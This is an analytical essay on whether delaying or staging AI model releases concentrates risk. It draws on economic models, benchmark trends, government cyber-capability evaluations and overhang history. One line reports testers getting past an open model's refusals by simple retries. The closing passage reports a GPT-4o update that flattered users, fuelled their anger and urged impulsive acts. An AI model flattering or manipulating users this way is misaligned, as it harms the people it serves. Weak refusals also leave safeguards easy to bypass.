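Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Testers usually resemble each other, so a fault that affects only young teenagers might never appear among 30,000 security engineers. Attackers also search for faults deliberately, and once one attacker finds a fault, the others can use it immediately. Some dangers arise only when many copies of a model work together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and a small stage may not include enough copies to reveal them.

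### Whether access for partners is enough

*Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that giving access only to selected partners would miss most of the benefits of public release. How much would be missed depends on the benefit.

Partners can find and repair flaws for everyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. A Polish response team found six in the operating system of a brand of network router. The makers released fixes in both cases, so users of the software are safer without needing access to any model. OpenAI sells these services and probably selected successful cases to report, but these results did not require a public release.

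The group of partners can also be large. Anthropic gave Mythos to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI expanded access to its security models to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Even so, a group of 3,000 users would have only a 26 per cent chance of encountering the fault in the example above.

The choice of partners matters as much as their number. Security engineers will find security flaws, but they will learn little about how a model affects schools or lonely people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access, so that testing reveals more kinds of use. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. OpenAI picks its own alpha testers and does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell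 who is missing.

A slow stage can also restrict the defenders it is supposed to help more than it restricts attackers. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

Partners can do least to provide the benefits that depend on wide use, such as giving schools a chance to adapt or spreading power beyond a few organisations. Staging by function answers this part of the objection better than staging by users. OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to Astra's general abilities within two days, but limited the most dangerous hacking abilities to a few users. The public got most of the advance at once, and if OpenAI later lifts the limits on hacking, the change will be smaller than releasing a whole new model.

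Blocking a dangerous function works only if the developer can separate it from the useful ones. For example, a developer can block requests for exploits and still sell a very good programming assistant. If the danger lies in a model's general ability to plan, persuade or pursue goals of its own, there is no single function to block, so the developer has to limit who can use the model or hold it back.

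## When one large step does more harm than several small ones

Delay concentrates risk only if harm grows more than proportionally with step size. The formula below, invented for illustration, shows how much the risk depends on that condition. It measures harm in arbitrary units.

### A formula for total harm

Suppose a company's best model gains *g* points of capability a month, and the company releases its newest model every *D* months over a period of *T* months. Each release is a step of *gD* points for the public, and the company makes *T*/*D* releases. If each step does harm equal to *k*(*gD*)^*p*, then

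total harm = *k* × *g*^*p* × *T* × *D*^(*p* − 1)

The number *k* only sets the scale. The power *p* matters most, because doubling the size of a step multiplies its harm by 2^*p*.

- **If *p* is above 1,** total harm rises with the interval between releases. This could happen if attackers can combine new abilities, or if security teams can cope with a few new threats at a time but not with ten.
- **If *p* is exactly 1,** the interval makes no difference. Each new ability does its own separate harm whenever it arrives.
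- **If *p* is below 1,** total harm falls with the interval. If every release forces schools to rewrite their rules, however small the release is, then fewer releases cause less disruption.

Over 24 months, with *g* and *k* both equal to 1 and *p* equal to 2, a company that releases every three months makes eight steps of three points. Each step does 9 units of harm, for a total of 72. A company that releases once a year makes two steps of twelve points, each doing 144 units of harm, for a total of 288. The public gains 24 points either way, but the yearly schedule does four times as much harm. With *p* at 1, both schedules do 24 units. With *p* at 0.5, the quarterly schedule does about 14 units and the yearly one about 7.

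### When safety work makes up for a larger step

A company can use a delay to make its next model safer. Suppose safety work multiplies the harm of each release by *e*^(−*mD*), where *m* is the monthly rate of progress and *D* is the number of months between releases. A longer interval then makes each step larger but also gives the company more time to reduce its harm.

With *p* at 2, the quarterly and yearly schedules do equal harm when 72*e*^(−3*m*) = 288*e*^(−12*m*). This gives *e*^(9*m*) = 4, so *m* is about 0.154, which means safety work has to remove about 14 per cent of the remaining harm every month.

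| Months between releases | No safety work | 5% cut a month | 14% cut a month | 26% cut a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| 3 | 72 | 62 | 45 | 29 |
| 6 | 144 | 107 | 57 | 24 |
| 12 | 288 | 158 | 45 | 8 |
| 24 | 576 | 173 | 14 | under 1 |

At the break-even rate, releasing every six months does more harm than releasing every three months or every twelve. The worst interval is (*p* − 1)/*m*, or about 6.5 months. Each additional three months of safety work cuts a release's harm by 37 per cent at this rate. But going from three months to six doubles the interval, while going from twelve to fifteen lengthens it by only a quarter. So as the interval lengthens, the step at first grows faster than safety work can compensate for, and later more slowly.

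A medium-length delay can therefore be the worst choice. A company that plans to wait a year but releases the system after six months may do more harm than if it had never waited.

The break-even rate depends on *p*. If *p* is 1.5, a cut of about 7 per cent a month makes the yearly schedule as safe as the quarterly one. If *p* is 3, the company needs a cut of about 27 per cent a month.

The formula also assumes that safety work on one model does not help with the next. If the work accumulates instead, each release benefits from everything the company has learned since the start. At 14 per cent a month, the quarterly schedule would then cause about 15 units of harm and the yearly one about 26, and the break-even rate would rise to about 21 per cent. Delay therefore looks best when each model needs its own safety work.

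### What the formula leaves out

Some dangers begin at a threshold. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen once it reaches 13 points, the size of the step that takes it there hardly matters. The public gets this ability in month 15 under the quarterly schedule and in month 24 under the yearly one, so the yearly schedule gives defenders nine more months to prepare if they know the ability is coming.

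The formula also counts the harm from every planned release, but a company can stop after a bad one. If it stops after the first quarterly release, the total harm is 9 units, compared with 144 from the first yearly release. When harm is irreversible, the chance to stop early is a strong reason for small steps, unless even the first step is enough to cause a disaster.

The example also omits rivals. If their releases bring publicly available capability to within three points of the company's newest model before each yearly release, the company's two releases do only 18 units of harm in total, though the rivals' releases also do harm.

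The formula also ignores the benefits of AI. The best model available to the public is on average 1.5 points behind the company's best under the quarterly schedule and six points behind under the yearly one.

Finally, the company learns to make its models safer simply by spending time on them. Suppose instead that safety work in the laboratory achieves nothing, but the company learns enough from each release to cut the harm of every later one by a quarter. The quarterly schedule then does about 32 units of harm and the yearly one 252, so the yearly schedule does almost eight times as much harm instead of four times as much.

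Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree for much the same reason.

### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

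In this model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors use the technology. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster arrives at a constant yearly rate, λ, so each year without one lowers the estimated probability of danger, μ. This probability falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a probability of 20 per cent and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8 per cent, and after 40 it is about 3 per cent.

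Waiting provides this evidence and leaves fewer sectors trapped if the news is bad. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the paper's formula, the first sector switches after about 18 years and half have switched by year 35.

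If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage the technology could do also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This result holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

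These figures come from an example and are not a timetable for releasing AI models. But the example resembles the situation of a company that withholds its newest AI while development continues, because the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. In the 60-year case, the last sectors to switch get a technology nearly three times as productive as their old one, all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman base the damage on how capable the technology is and which sectors use it, and count no extra harm from a sudden change. Their case for waiting therefore leaves out the main worry of people who oppose delay.

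They defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they concede that early use might teach people more, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans challenged the assumption that people can discover a technology's harms without any real-world use, which he calls "lab learning". In the two-period model in his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people can discover the harm only by using the technology, which he calls "learning by doing". If a tenth of the economy uses a harmful technology in the first period, society has a one in ten chance of discovering the harm, and if everyone uses it, society is certain to find out.

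The table applies his model to invented numbers to show how much of the economy should use AI in the first period. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period if everyone uses it, and does damage of 2 if it is harmful. The second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. A laboratory would find a real danger four times out of five.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
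|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | All | 78% | All | None |
| 52% | None | All | 46% | None | None |
| 60% | None | All | None | None | None |

If there is a 60 per cent chance that AI is harmful, full use brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (a benefit of 1 minus expected damage of 1.2). But it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If AI is harmful, society stops using it. If it is safe, society gains 1 in the second period, and the 40 per cent chance of that gain is worth 0.36 today. Full use in the first period is therefore worth 0.16 overall.

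If society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it, the same experiment is a mistake. At 52 per cent, a partial trial is still worthwhile because it may reveal the danger before the rest of the economy adopts AI. At 40 per cent, people who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should adopt it in only part of the economy. When people can learn about the danger only by using AI, and can't undo that use, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists more willing to try it.

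The laboratory columns explain most of the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. If tests can find the danger and use is irreversible, even an optimist should wait for the results. If use is reversible, there is no need to wait for test results or to use AI early to learn, so the decision depends only on whether AI looks worthwhile now.

Gans thought laboratory tests work well for products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, such as many drugs and building materials, but less well when AI changes how people behave. A test might show that students learn less when a chatbot does their homework, without showing how schools and students adapt over the following years.

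He also found that if a government builds defences that make harmful AI less damaging, it gains less from discovering early that the AI is harmful. When use is reversible, this weakens the case for rushing AI into use to learn about it. But when use is irreversible and people learn in the laboratory, better defences make earlier adoption more attractive.

### If a small test can teach a lot

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn from use, but in their model a small test can be disproportionately informative. The chance of learning something is (*n*/κ)^α, where *n* is the number of testers, κ is the number that would guarantee learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1 per cent of κ has a 10 per cent chance, and a test with a quarter of κ has a 50 per cent chance.

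The best policy in this model resembles a staged release. The regulator allows immediate full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it requires a test with a limited number of users, then either approves wide release or withdraws the system.

The right size for the test depends on the ratio of society's expected later gain per person from the information to the expected net harm from each additional tester now. Suppose α is 0.5 and only a test on the whole population would guarantee an answer. The regulator should then test on 1 per cent of the population if the ratio is 0.2, and on 25 per cent if it is 1.

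Developers in the model also choose to run tests, but they make them too large and later release some systems that do more harm than good. They do this because they bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on the expected harm would not fully solve this, since the regulator would need to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

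The paper's conclusion has changed between versions. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, a compulsory test followed by a decision on approval achieves the best outcome exactly. The case for staging therefore depends on the assumptions economists make about developers and about the tools available to regulators.

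Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of such a test. The example fits only loosely, because Anthropic chose partners who could repair software, and they were not typical of the people who would later use a public model.

Their policy also works only if the regulator can withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, testing has no role in their model, and the regulator should either approve the system or ban it. That seems too strict, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from trying a system on a few people and sparing everyone else if it goes wrong. Gans's model keeps that benefit, so a partial trial can be the best choice in it even when nobody can undo the trial.

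### If researchers learn most once the system exists

Bostrom considers the different decision of when to launch a superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if it goes well and brings medicine that stops ageing. On these numbers, launching at once would give people a longer life expectancy than never launching, even with an almost 97 per cent risk that it kills everyone.

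Launching at once is usually not the best choice, because safety work can reduce the risk, but people continue to die of other causes while they wait. To simplify his calculation, suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from other causes each year.

- If safety work cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once. Waiting a year saves fewer people than it costs.
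- If it cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years, until the risk is just under 20 per cent.
- If it cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year, they should wait less than two years, until the risk is about 1 per cent.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress soon finishes the job.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system in a controlled setting and use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. He therefore favours developing quickly and then pausing, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

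He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, with an average of 50 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Leaving aside the safety work done in the meantime, one pass would lower the average to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. A developer should therefore launch sooner if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

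All this learning takes place before the public uses the system, so Bostrom can recommend a pause in deployment without stopping the learning. Under Gans's learning by doing, such a pause would stop it. But Bostrom's model has only one launch, with no weaker systems released along the way, so it can't show whether one large step is worse than several small ones. Bostrom does warn that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause in AI development, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, before the world has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems.

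Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting only the interests of people who are already alive, many of whom would die during a long delay. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk of extinction, and he argued in 2003 that this view could justify very long delays.

### Rivals and speed limits

Competition can make a company release too early even if everyone agrees on the dangers. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models two companies whose systems become better and safer the longer the companies work on them. The company that releases first gets more of the market.

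Suppose quality after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), and companies discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. Qi's formulas imply that a company without rivals would release after about 2.4 years, at 91 per cent of the best possible quality. A company with one rival would release after about 0.7 years, at 51 per cent, if the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market.

Qi found that a compulsory waiting period could increase risk. If a company has to freeze its model and submit it for review three months before release, it can stop work three months earlier than it otherwise would and keep the same release date. The public then gets a model with three months' less work on it. A minimum safety standard doesn't have this problem, because submitting early doesn't help a company pass.

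The argument is persuasive for models that are dangerous because they are unfinished. It fits Mythos poorly, because its danger came from its skill at hacking. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the opposite, that damage grows with capability, in which case extra months of development can make a model more dangerous.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can grow but can't be reduced. People learn about it both from use and from the passage of time, but the regulator doesn't know what a company has learned privately or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The paper shows that the regulator's safest policy is a cap on the technology's scale that rises over time and changes as the regulator learns more. With a finite number of possible scales, it is also the only policy this safe that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon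 halfway. In a related result, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that adjustable quotas protect best against the worst case when the regulator is also learning.

A speed limit does not prevent a large step. Suppose the cap rises by three points every three months and reaches twelve in month twelve. A company that has released nothing all year can then release a twelve-point model. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company that stays below the cap does society no harm and may do some good, because it slows down only when it has a reason to fear bad news.

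This result depends on the generous assumption that a company learns at every level on the way up and can stop at any of them, even if it makes the whole climb in one period. A company that releases a much stronger model to everyone on the same day cannot learn at the levels in between or stop at one of them. To apply a speed limit to public release, a regulator would also have to cap the size of each step.

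Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases in which waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. They assume that making it safer is harder once it is widely used. A speed limit is still the best policy in these cases.

### Why the papers disagree

The papers give different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from and whether society can change its mind.

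| Paper | What reveals the danger | What makes the harm larger | Can society go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | More capable technology in more sectors | Only in some sectors |
| Gans | Use, or laboratory tests | Wider use | He compares both cases |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited test | More users | Yes, in the main model |
| Bostrom | Study of the finished system | Too little safety work | No |
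| Qi | Nothing, because companies already know | Lower quality | Qi does not consider it |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both use and time | Larger scale, if the technology is harmful | No |

Acemoglu and Lensman count lost output as the harm of waiting, while Bostrom mainly counts the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Two people could agree on every fact about a model's dangers and still choose different delays because one has more to lose by waiting.

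None of the models in the table includes extra harm from sudden advances, which is the effect *p* represents in the formula, so these papers can't show whether withholding a model concentrates risk. A high *p* could make Acemoglu and Lensman's slow adoption more dangerous if each sector eventually receives a much stronger technology at once. It would also strengthen Gans's case for early use when people can reverse that use.

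Whether to delay a release also depends on the kind of danger. A company can learn in the laboratory whether a model writes working exploits, and a wrong decision to release it may be impossible to undo, so the assumptions that favour waiting are reasonable for that ability. The same model's effect on schools will show up mainly through use, and a school can change a policy that fails. This difference supports releasing different functions at different times.

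## Whether capability piles up during a delay

Delaying a release leads to a larger jump in the capability available to the public only if the developer keeps improving its models in the meantime and nobody else releases anything as good. Benchmark scores provide a rough check on both assumptions.

### What a four-month hold adds

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a little over a year earlier, scores 130. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, a frontier company that withholds its newest models for four months gains nearly five points in private, roughly the difference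 between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

Five points would be a large step. In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, the record for reasoning models rose twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026, by about two points on average. The only rise larger than 3.2 points came in December 2024, when o1 added six.

Mythos comes close to a real test. The public waited fifteen weeks longer than Anthropic's staff, long enough for the frontier to advance by four points. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, compared with 157.7 for the company's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.8. That was a step of almost five points for people who used only Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, in April, so the step for the public as a whole was 0.8 points, one of the smallest in the series. Each score has a margin of error of about three points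 either way, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro may be equally capable.

Epoch's table also allows a rough estimate of how large the step would have been if Anthropic had released a model with Fable 5's score earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Best public model at the time | Step for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 6.3 points |
| 7 April, when Anthropic announced access for partners | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 3.9 points |
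| 9 June, the actual release of Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.8 points |

On these figures, waiting made the step smaller, because OpenAI kept releasing better models while Anthropic held back. The real effect was probably smaller than the table shows, because the Mythos that staff used in February was an early version and may have been weaker than Fable 5. If so, releasing it then would have been a smaller step than 6.3 points.

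### How a developer's lead limits the step

Suppose frontier models gain *g* points a month. A developer has released nothing for *t* months, and its newest model is *L* months ahead of the best product from anyone else. Then

step for the public = *g* × (the smaller of *t* and *L*)

At 14 points a year, *g* is about 1.2 points a month. If a developer with a one-month lead releases nothing for a year, its next release will still be a step of only about 1.2 points. With a four-month lead, the step is 4.7 points whether the developer waits four months or twelve. A year's wait produces a 14-point step only if rivals are at least a year behind.

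The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on which company waits. OpenAI built ten of the thirteen models in Epoch's record series. Just before Fable 5 came out, the best public model from a company other than OpenAI was Opus 4.8, four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. That gap equals a little over three months of progress at the usual rate, so rivals would have taken longer to make up for a delay by OpenAI than OpenAI took to make up for Anthropic's delay.

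When one company delays a release, its rivals do not always release a more capable model soon. None of the models in Epoch's table that came out after Fable 5 scored higher, although the trend line rose by about three points between June and September. A company whose unreleased models had improved at the trend rate could have raised the top public score by about three points with a single release at the end of that summer.

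The limit disappears if the leading companies all hold back together, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed. Developers further behind would then set the public frontier, and a later release from either company could be a much larger step. A developer's lead can also grow during a delay if the unreleased model speeds up the developer's research.

### Jumps that an average hides

A general index can understate gains in the abilities that make a model dangerous. If an index averages 20 skills, and a new model gains 60 points in hacking and nothing in the other 19, the index rises by only three points, even though the model has become much more useful to attackers. Epoch's index is more elaborate than a simple average, but any single score for general ability has this weakness.

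A difference of 0.8 points on Epoch's index can hide much larger differences in particular skills. Fable 5's results in mathematics are a harmless example. The Decoder reported that on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 solved about 75 per cent and Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had solved fewer than 10 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 beat the previous leader by seven points on a test of factual knowledge.

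For hacking, the best public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

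| Model | Who could use it | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The public | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic's partners | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The public | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Anthropic's partners | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The public | 1 |

The second result for Mythos is direct evidence that capability grows while a developer withholds a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that large gains do not always require a new model, because developers keep improving existing ones. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck, but the success at Cooling Tower makes it less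 likely that luck explains all of the improvement.

But the public got a model that could complete The Last Ones before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it matched the first Mythos result but not the later one. Safeguards also made the public version less useful to attackers than the test score suggests.

AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the successor to a model withheld for four months could handle tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), compared with 1.4 times at the older rate.

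Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. It also could not tell whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. If jumps like this are common, the length of a delay is a poor predictor of how much capability will build up during it. One month could add very little, and the next could add an ability that no public model has.

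### How quickly open models catch up

Rivals' open models matter most for misuse, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far these models lag behind closed ones at hacking.

The strongest open model AISI tested, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data on general ability, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

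If open models stayed four to seven months behind in hacking, they would match the first version of Mythos between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models released before the jump in April. AISI also tested only two open models and made no special effort to get their best performance, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

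The Chinese company Moonshot provided an early test when it released Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. By then, four closed models available to the public had already completed it in tests. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

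Kimi K3 was further behind at turning known flaws into working attacks. In 41 tests on the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 on average. An open model had therefore matched part of what made Mythos alarming within about three and a half months, but not the most dangerous part.

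If a developer waits seven months, attackers may already be able to download a similar model whose safeguards barely slow them down. DeepSeek's open model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### What builds up when training stops

Pausing training prevents a developer from building up hidden models, but better chips and methods may accumulate instead. The overhang argument against pauses is that AI could then advance very fast once the pause ends, as Bostrom warned.

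Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. A developer could then train its next model with 32 times as much computing power after a five-year pause, but only about 8 per cent more after a six-week pause. The argument is therefore far stronger against long pauses than against short ones, unless researchers make an important discovery during a short pause.

Some people instead want AI to advance faster now. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mentions the hope that this would make later progress smoother or slower. The AI safety company Conjecture rejected such reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It wrote that for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI above 10 per cent, speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad, and only extreme circumstances could justify it.

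A commenter on the post guessed that if developers made AI look a year more advanced today, the most powerful systems would arrive only half a year sooner, because investors would still need time to raise money, chip makers to build factories, and students to train. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, when progress would be slower. The loss and the gain would cancel out if a year close to the most dangerous systems is worth two of today's years.

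The same reasoning applies to slowing down. A one-year slowdown would gain a year now and lose half a year later. If later years are worth twice as much, the gain and loss cancel out. If they are worth one and a half times as much, the slowdown gains the equivalent of a quarter of a year, and if they are worth three times as much, it loses half a year. Nobody has measured how much time would be lost later or how much more that time is worth, so both figures are guesses.

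The commenter thought faster progress had probably been good until around the time of GPT-3 and harmful since then, but less harmful than people who ignored the later slowdown would expect. Another commenter looked at preliminary data on past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slows later ones. If that holds for AI, hurrying now would not make later progress slower.

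This argument also applies to a company that keeps training but withholds its models. Investors, product developers and students respond to the AI they can see. If a company reveals several months of progress at once, they may all respond in a rush. The company's rivals may then get more money and staff than they would have after a series of smaller releases, an effect that benchmark scores would not measure.

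### Whether other technologies show an overhang

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which an outside cause temporarily stopped a technology's progress and progress then caught up with the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found only one case that came close.

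The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people had put much money into the record, so a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

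Heninger also considered optical cables, which stalled and then returned to their trend. But that pause came from a technical problem, since engineers needed three improvements to work together before they could build the next generation. The American navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in a forum discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. This example is weak because the size of a navy depends mostly on international tensions, and the navies of the other great powers did not follow the same pattern.

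He offered several reasons why overhangs might be rare:

- **Governments seldom lift a ban completely.** In 1974 American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The ban ended the following year, but the rules that replaced it were strict, and they are still tighter than before the ban.
- **Money and people leave.** Investors can move elsewhere quickly once they doubt a technology's future. Skilled staff leave more slowly, but are also harder to win back.
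- **Suppliers slow down too.** AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips. If they stopped training, chip makers would have less reason to improve them.

Heninger concluded that an overhang was plausible but should not be expected by default, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or slower.

His evidence is reassuring about a ban that lasts for years, but much less so about a company that pauses for a few weeks. Investors would be very unlikely to abandon AI in that time, staff would keep their jobs, and the company could keep receiving chips. It could also end the pause completely on a date it chose, so none of his reasons for doubting an overhang would apply. The overhang would still be limited, because little can accumulate in a few weeks.

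### When a rival releases first

People usually cite Google's chatbots as a warning about waiting too long. In May 2021 the company presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but let outsiders try it only in small, limited trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Less than ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

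Google had worked on the technology for almost two years without releasing it, but Bard was not a large step for the public because people already had ChatGPT. The danger came from Google's rush to release it. Google had delayed partly to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it made one as soon as a competitor forced it to act. A company that plans thorough tests for a model it is withholding should therefore finish them early in the delay, because it may not control when the delay ends.

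The same events also count against releasing early. Google hurried because OpenAI had released a product, and it would have had less reason to rush if OpenAI had also waited. OpenAI considered this problem before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes "acceleration risk", the danger that companies will race each other, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI closer. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing, publicity and sales approach would affect this risk. The forecasters expected that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce it.

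OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing and did not wait another six, so nobody can test the forecast. But the forecast is still evidence against the view that delay always makes competition more dangerous. Rivals have less to copy and less reason to panic when the leading company waits, though a company that waits, as Google did, while another is about to release something similar may end up rushing.

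### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued in the new policy that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it wanted the whole industry to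 do.

Going by Epoch's figures, Anthropic would fall roughly 14 points behind if it stopped improving its models for a year while the frontier kept advancing at the usual rate. If it stopped for six weeks, it would fall about 1.6 points behind, which is less than the margin of error on most of the scores. Kaplan's reason is a strong argument against an open-ended promise to stop, since Anthropic could not know beforehand how long it would need to stop. It is a much weaker argument against a short pause, and in November Anthropic chose to delay its next round of pre-training even though its policy no longer required it to.

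The argument is even weaker against delaying only a public release, because the company's research continues. But the company loses sales, and over a long delay the lost income could leave it with less money for computing power.

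## What testing finds and what only release shows

A company that withholds a model cannot learn from how the public uses it. Supporters of early release think no amount of testing can replace those lessons. Their best-known example is a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides praising them, it agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

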